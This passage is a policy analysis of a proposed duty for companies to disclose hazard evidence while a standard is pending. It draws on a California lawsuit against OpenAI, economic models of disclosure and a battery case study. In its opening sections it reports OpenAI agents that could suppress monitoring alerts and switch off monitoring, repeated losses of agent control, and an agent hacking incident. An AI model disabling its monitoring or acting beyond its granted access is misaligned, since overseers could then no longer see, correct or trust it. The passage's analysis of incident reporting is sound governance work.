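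SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the older Unfair Competition Law again gives California an easier route. The state would only have to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public, whereas under SB 53 it would have to connect them to a catastrophic risk, which that law defines with high thresholds for deaths and damage.

The best candidate for an SB 53 report may be a different incident. Bonta notes in the complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The deception clause might well apply if an agent actually did this to hide its activity and the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI announced the finding itself, so the public heard about it whether or not the state received a confidential report.

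British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting and alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The case involves an alleged failure to disclose a danger, although the danger came from a user rather than an AI agent.

California accuses OpenAI of withholding information from state investigators. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. This allegation is more serious than anything in the Medicare timeline, because a subpoena creates a duty to answer that did not exist before.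 It is also one side's account of a dispute that was about seven weeks old. Companies routinely negotiate over how much a subpoena covers, and the state can ask a judge to enforce it.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," but the others may not have been similar. OpenAI had reported losses of control, some of which may have harmed nobody outside the company. The figure of 80 is compatible with Kwon's statement that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations, since one incident can affect several of them.

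OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office. If other developers have the same problem, OpenAI may be better able to argue that its testing was no worse than normal for the industry. But neither Anthropic's failures nor the reports published after July affect whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate, so they do not answer the claim about misleading statements.

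California wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two companies, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But a court could instead count individual communications as violations, as a California trial judge did in a case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. An appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in that case in 2022. If a court counted that way here, the claim about misleading statements could cost OpenAI far more than the incidents.

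California sued OpenAI even though it had a financial reason to leave the company alone. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Jordan had suspected that a similar interest in General Motors led federal officials to treat the Volt leniently.

The lawsuit may also affect how much developers disclose. Much of the state's case relies on what OpenAI found and reported, including the count of 80 and the agents that could disable monitoring. A competitor's lawyers might reasonably conclude that searching less for hazards, or writing less down, is safer. The CPSC lets companies report a hazard while denying that it exists, but the same rule here would only partly solve the problem, because companies could still face penalties for the hazard. Bonta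 could answer that he is suing over unsafe testing and false assurances, and that a company should not escape liability for either by admitting it afterwards. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

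## Whether a pending standard should add a duty to disclose

Reporting duties in US law mostly depend on the hazard, not on whether a rule is pending. Elementis could therefore attack the evidence behind OSHA's chromium limit while holding a study of the kind OSHA had requested. A legislature could close this gap by adding a duty that applies only while a standard is pending. A company whose product the standard would cover would have to disclose evidence of a relevant hazard, even if no ordinary reporting law required it.

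The argument for an added duty to disclose has four premises: only one party has evidence of the hazard, that party gains from keeping quiet, the evidence would change the standard, and the standard will be hard to reverse. If all four are true, officials will probably adopt the wrong standard and keep it for years.

### The argument and the objections to it

Evidence is useful to a standard-setter only if it would change the decision. The liver tumors in Maltoni's animals might well have changed the decision in 1973, but OSHA saw no need to analyze the four-plant chromium study. A company often can't tell in advance whether officials will find its evidence important.

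Early evidence may also be wrong, and a false alarm during a comment period could produce a needlessly strict rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill, discusses what an international scientific report calls the "evidence dilemma." Acting on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The risk of acting on weak evidence is a weaker objection to disclosure than to regulation, because officials who know that a result is preliminary can give it less weight. The objection is stronger if companies report every odd result. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that wider mandatory reporting burdens both companies and authorities, particularly if people have to read each report.

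The premise that only one party has the evidence is true of the battery company's laboratory result and of most tests on unreleased AI models, but it is less true of some famous cases. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Their projections agreed with those of independent academics, so governments could have learned the same thing from them. ExxonMobil was mainly hiding its agreement with those academics, so an added duty to disclose would have exposed the company's inconsistency but told climate scientists little that was new.

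A company that is the only source of information about a hazard can avoid having anything to disclose by not testing for it. This is the most serious objection to an added duty, and economists have studied it in some detail.

Some standards are very hard to reverse. OSHA's old chromium limit lasted for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives another example, the internet, whose designers wrote the early protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines in a day, but the weaknesses it exploited were still there after he was convicted. Other standards are easier to correct. Evidence that comes too late for one revision of a UL battery standard can influence the next.

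Publishing a dangerous detail is even harder to reverse than adopting a bad rule. If a developer put a method for defeating its model's safeguards in a public docket, nobody could withdraw it. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favored sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. Some thought that showing how one failure leads to another in a risk model would often be more useful to others than giving its exact numbers. Limiting disclosure in this way would meet most of the objection, but an agency would have trouble basing a rule on evidence it cannot publish.

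The last premise is that the company gains from silence. Tobacco companies clearly did. They had private research confirming that smoking was harmful when they lobbied for a single line of warning on cigarette packs instead of something stronger. The California report adds that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. OpenAI's interest in hiding the Medicare breach is much less obvious. A company can also keep quiet because its lawyers are cautious or because nobody thought to tell the agency. Silence weakens the standard whatever the reason, so a duty to disclose should not require proof of motive.

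Companies could object that forcing them to speak burdens their right to petition the government. The objection is strong if the duty begins when a company submits a comment, because a small manufacturer might then skip the comment period to avoid searching its files. Applying the duty to every company whose product the standard would cover removes that incentive. A company would still have to supply facts that hurt its own case, as it already does under section 15(b), but it could still argue that those facts were unimportant. Courts would probably be more skeptical of a duty to volunteer facts directly to legislators, so having companies report to an agency that then informs Congress would be safer.

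### Whether a duty would reduce testing

Economists have mostly studied disclosure between sellers and buyers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. Otherwise they have too much incentive to investigate, because they can use good results and hide bad ones. Two important assumptions are that the seller and the buyer know equally little before the investigation and that the seller has all the bargaining power.

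Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a less definite conclusion about companies that sell to consumers. In their model, each company makes a different product and can pay to learn the product's expected harm. It can then choose to prove the result to consumers. Consumers know the general range of risks but cannot tell whether a silent company has found something bad or has never looked.

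Suppose the average product causes $10 of harm and consumers assume $12 for any product whose maker is silent. A company whose test finds $8 of harm will announce the result, but one whose test finds $15 will keep quiet and sell its product as if the figure were $12. If the law made it disclose the $15, it would sell less or have to lower its price, so testing would be worth less. Companies therefore test more when they are allowed to stay silent.

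Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers all the information companies have, but companies collect more information when disclosure is voluntary. Under mandatory disclosure, companies will probably test too little, because they pay for the test but consumers get part of the benefit. In a version of the model where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society. Shavell's seller does not have this problem because it has all the bargaining power.

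If companies are liable for all the harm their products cause, even when they weren't careless, consumers don't need to know the risk before buying, and the two disclosure rules work equally well. If companies are liable only when they were careless, the original result still holds.

This research gives less support to silence about hazards than it may seem to. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the social gain from voluntary disclosure comes entirely from additional favorable test results. Companies that find a serious enough risk never volunteer it, so the extra testing they do under a voluntary rule would not reveal additional serious hazards to a regulator. It could provide more evidence that products are safe, which would help an agency that was about to adopt an unnecessarily strict rule. Polinsky and Shavell also observe that if the government could perfectly control how much companies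 test, it should make them disclose the results.

A company that already suspects a problem, however, may choose not to investigate if it would have to disclose what it finds. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations. If the law makes her disclose a surveyor's report, she may not hire a surveyor, because without a report buyers can't tell her house from sounder ones that nobody has surveyed. A battery company that had received complaints about hot packs would have a similar reason not to open one and inspect it.

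Bar-Gill and Porat still found mandatory disclosure better in their basic model, but voluntary disclosure could be better when the cost of investigating varies or when owners make improvements before selling. They also considered requiring the seller to disclose after signing the contract, which preserves more of the incentive to investigate. The equivalent here would be requiring a report after the agency had issued its rule, which would be too late to influence the rule unless the agency could easily revise it.

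They also point out that a right to keep quiet is worth little if the other side can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. An agency could ask every company that question in its notice of proposed rulemaking. Companies could decline to answer, but a false answer could be a crime under section 1001. Asking a standard question would take much less effort than passing a new statute, and if a company refused to answer, officials would at least know where to look.

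These results are theoretical and do not measure how much testing a real duty would prevent. There is better evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which reports an experiment on markets for AI systems, reviews studies of nutrition labels. Those studies found that makers of healthier foods tended to volunteer nutrition information, makers of less healthy ones often did not, and mandatory labels changed what people bought.

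### A numerical example

A simple model shows how much testing a duty to disclose could discourage before it did more harm than good. Suppose a hazard is present in 20 percent of cases and, under a lax rule, costs society 100 when present. A strict rule prevents the harm but costs 30 whether or not the hazard is present. An agency with no further evidence should choose the lax rule, because its expected cost is only 20. If the agency learns that the hazard is present, it should choose the strict rule and save 70.

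Companies test with probability *t* and volunteer a share *d* of the hazards they find. If a hazard is present, the agency therefore learns of it with probability *td*. The chance of a hazard is 20 percent and learning of it saves 70, so the expected saving is 14*td* and the expected cost is 20 − 14*td*.

A duty to disclose raises *d* to 1 but lowers testing to *t′*, which makes the expected cost 20 − 14*t′*. The duty helps only if *t′* is greater than *td*. If companies without the duty would test 80 percent of the time and volunteer 40 percent of the hazards they find, the expected cost is 15.52, and the duty lowers it only if they still test more than 32 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32).

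| Probability of testing under the duty | Expected cost | Change from 15.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no effect on testing) | 8.80 | 6.72 lower |
| 0.60 | 11.60 | 3.92 lower |
| 0.32 | 15.52 | None |
| 0.20 | 17.20 | 1.68 higher |

Testing would have to fall by more than 60 percent before the duty did harm. In general, the duty helps as long as the share of testing that survives is larger than the share of hazards companies disclosed voluntarily before it. It does the most good in industries that disclose very little voluntarily. If companies already disclosed 90 percent of the hazards they found, a fall in testing of more than 10 percent would outweigh the benefit.

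In the model, every company obeys the duty and every test is right. If companies disclosed only 70 percent of their findings under the duty, the break-even point for testing would rise from 0.32 to about 0.46. If a test wrongly failed one safe product in ten, and companies volunteered false alarms as often as real ones, the 14 in the formula would fall to 11.6. The duty would then save less, but the break-even point would still be 0.32.

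Officials in the model also draw no conclusions from a company's silence, and this omission matters more. If companies published every clean result, products with no published result would make up 29.6 percent of the total, and 46 percent of those would be hazardous. At that level of risk the strict rule has the lower expected cost, so an agency could apply it to every product whose maker was silent. The expected cost would then drop to 10.8 without a duty to disclose, and adding the duty would lower it further only if testing stayed above about 0.66. But an agency can do this only if it decides product by product, as the NRC does with reactor designs, and the CPSC is writing one rule for all the batteries it covers.

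The model also leaves out the cost of testing, harm from leaked details, the time between a test and the final rule, and the possibility that a company will quietly fix a hazard it has found. Quiet fixes make testing valuable even when the agency never hears about the hazard, so a fall in testing would do more damage than the table shows. Nobody has good figures for *t*, *d* or *t′* in any of the industries discussed here.

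### A possible duty

The duty should apply to companies that make, sell or develop a product that a pending standard would cover. For a federal rule, the duty could begin when the agency publishes a proposal or an advance notice and end when the agency issues the final rule or withdraws the proposal. For a bill, it could begin when a committee schedules a hearing or vote. Companies need a public starting date because they may not know about informal talks.

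The duty to disclose could apply to information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a hazard exists and that would help officials choose between the proposed options. The second condition would have covered the industry's chromium study, which EPA's existing guidance did not cover. The agency should use its notice to list the kinds of evidence it needs, so that companies have fair warning. The duty should also extend to what a company should have known (constructive knowledge), so that it gains less by ignoring complaints.

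The duty to disclose should also cover near misses and dangerous test results. Sidhu and colleagues found that most official definitions of an AI incident require actual harm. Nuclear regulation shows that a broader duty is workable. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a plant operator that notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 after its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although no harm had resulted.

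A company could have five working days from the trigger to send a short first notice and 15 to send a fuller report. The first notice would describe the evidence and its uncertainty. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for serious AI incidents follows a similar sequence, with only the likely cause required at first and the definite cause left to the final report. Kwon's remark about sharing partial information early also supports reporting in two steps. Urgent dangers need a shorter deadline. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

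The report should go to the agency writing the rule or, if the standard is in a bill, to the agency that would enforce it. If a private committee is drafting the standard, the regulator should receive the report and give the committee a summary, since the committee may include the company's competitors.

The agency would keep the full report confidential but place a summary in the rulemaking record. The summary would describe the hazard and the strength of the evidence, but omit the company's name, its trade secrets and any instructions an attacker could use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends broad categories that each contain enough reports to hide any one of them, although this gives less detail. That will not work in an industry with four companies, because everyone can guess which one a report came from. For consumer products, Congress would also have to amend section 6(b)(5).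 The agency might still have to repeat the company's test to have evidence it could publish.

Early notice needs some legal protection, or lawsuits like California's against OpenAI may discourage other developers from reporting. The law could provide that a first notice is not an admission, that nobody may use it in court to prove a defect, and that a company owes no penalty for an honest mistake that it promptly corrects. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that European aviation law combines mandatory reports with non-punitive treatment of the people who make them. The protection should cover only the notice, because if it also covered the hazard, a company could avoid paying injured customers by reporting it.

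The penalty should be a daily fine based on the company's revenue, because DuPont's settlement shows how little a fixed sum can matter to a large company. The fine should not depend on anyone being hurt, and it should go to the government rather than to buyers. In Dye's model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a seller discloses less often when it must pay buyers higher damages for withholding information. A likely explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. A fine paid to the government should avoid this.

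Enforcement would depend heavily on employees, because an agency cannot easily discover an undisclosed test. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation. They recommend protection, anonymous reporting and rewards of 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Their sample consists of famous cases in which someone spoke up, so it offers little evidence about people who stayed silent. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a comment period may last only 60 days, so a report could still come after it closes.

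Federal whistleblower protection often requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger," which an engineer with one worrying AI test result may not have. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The same reasonable-belief test would suit a disclosure duty that covers preliminary evidence.

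Agencies should have a matching duty. An agency with evidence of a hazard relevant to a standard it is negotiating should put a summary in the record within five working days, whether the evidence came from a company or from its own tests. It should also send the summary to any other agency working on the standard and to congressional committees considering a related bill. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments on similar criteria, including whether they have formal arrangements for passing on incident information and whether they publish records of how they handled specific incidents.

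The agency's duty should begin earlier than the companies', when the agency first negotiates terms with outsiders, because it knows that it is negotiating. NHTSA would then have had to disclose Hughes's preliminary finding about the Volt by August 5, 2011, about three months before the fire became public. An agency could delay publishing a summary that would help attackers, but it should have to give the full report to a congressional committee in the meantime.

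### The battery company under the added duty

The CPSC's proposal has been public since June 24, so the duty already applies when the laboratory finds the charging fault on July 27, 2026. The company sends its first notice by August 3. It reports that the pack recharges while dangerously hot, that two returned packs are scorched, and that it has not yet confirmed the cause. The company might have had until August 11 to report under section 15(b).

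By August 10 the Commission adds an unnamed summary to the record and sends it to the Senate committee handling the battery bill. According to the summary, a pack can meet UL 2271 and still have this fault, which bears directly on whether the existing voluntary standard is adequate. Fire departments and other manufacturers have two weeks to respond before comments close on August 24.

The company's fuller report is due on August 17. Suppose its engineers find by then that a customer's faulty charger scorched both packs. The Commission corrects the summary a week before the deadline, and the company owes no penalty for the first notice. The laboratory result is still valid, but the case for urgency is weaker.

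In September the company's lobbyist tells Senate staff that its packs pass every UL test. The staff know from the summary that a pack can pass and still have the fault, but they don't know that this company's packs have it. They can ask the lobbyist, who may refuse to answer. The added duty also doesn't change how the law treats a lie in a private meeting.

The new duty makes this company report about a week earlier and gives commenters a summary they would not otherwise see. It probably doesn't discourage much testing, because the company already had to report under section 15(b). The effect would be larger for an AI developer with no ordinary duty to report a break-in. If lawmakers had treated the California legislation of August 2026 as a pending standard, OpenAI would have owed a first notice of the Medicare breach by August 19, before the legislature's session ended. A developer with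 no ordinary duty to report would also have more reason to stop searching its old records.

The duty would have produced no disclosure if the battery company had never tested a hot pack. The three complaints from May might count as constructive knowledge, but the Commission would first have to find out about them. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the Commission require each manufacturer to run the proposed hot-charging test and submit the result before comments close.
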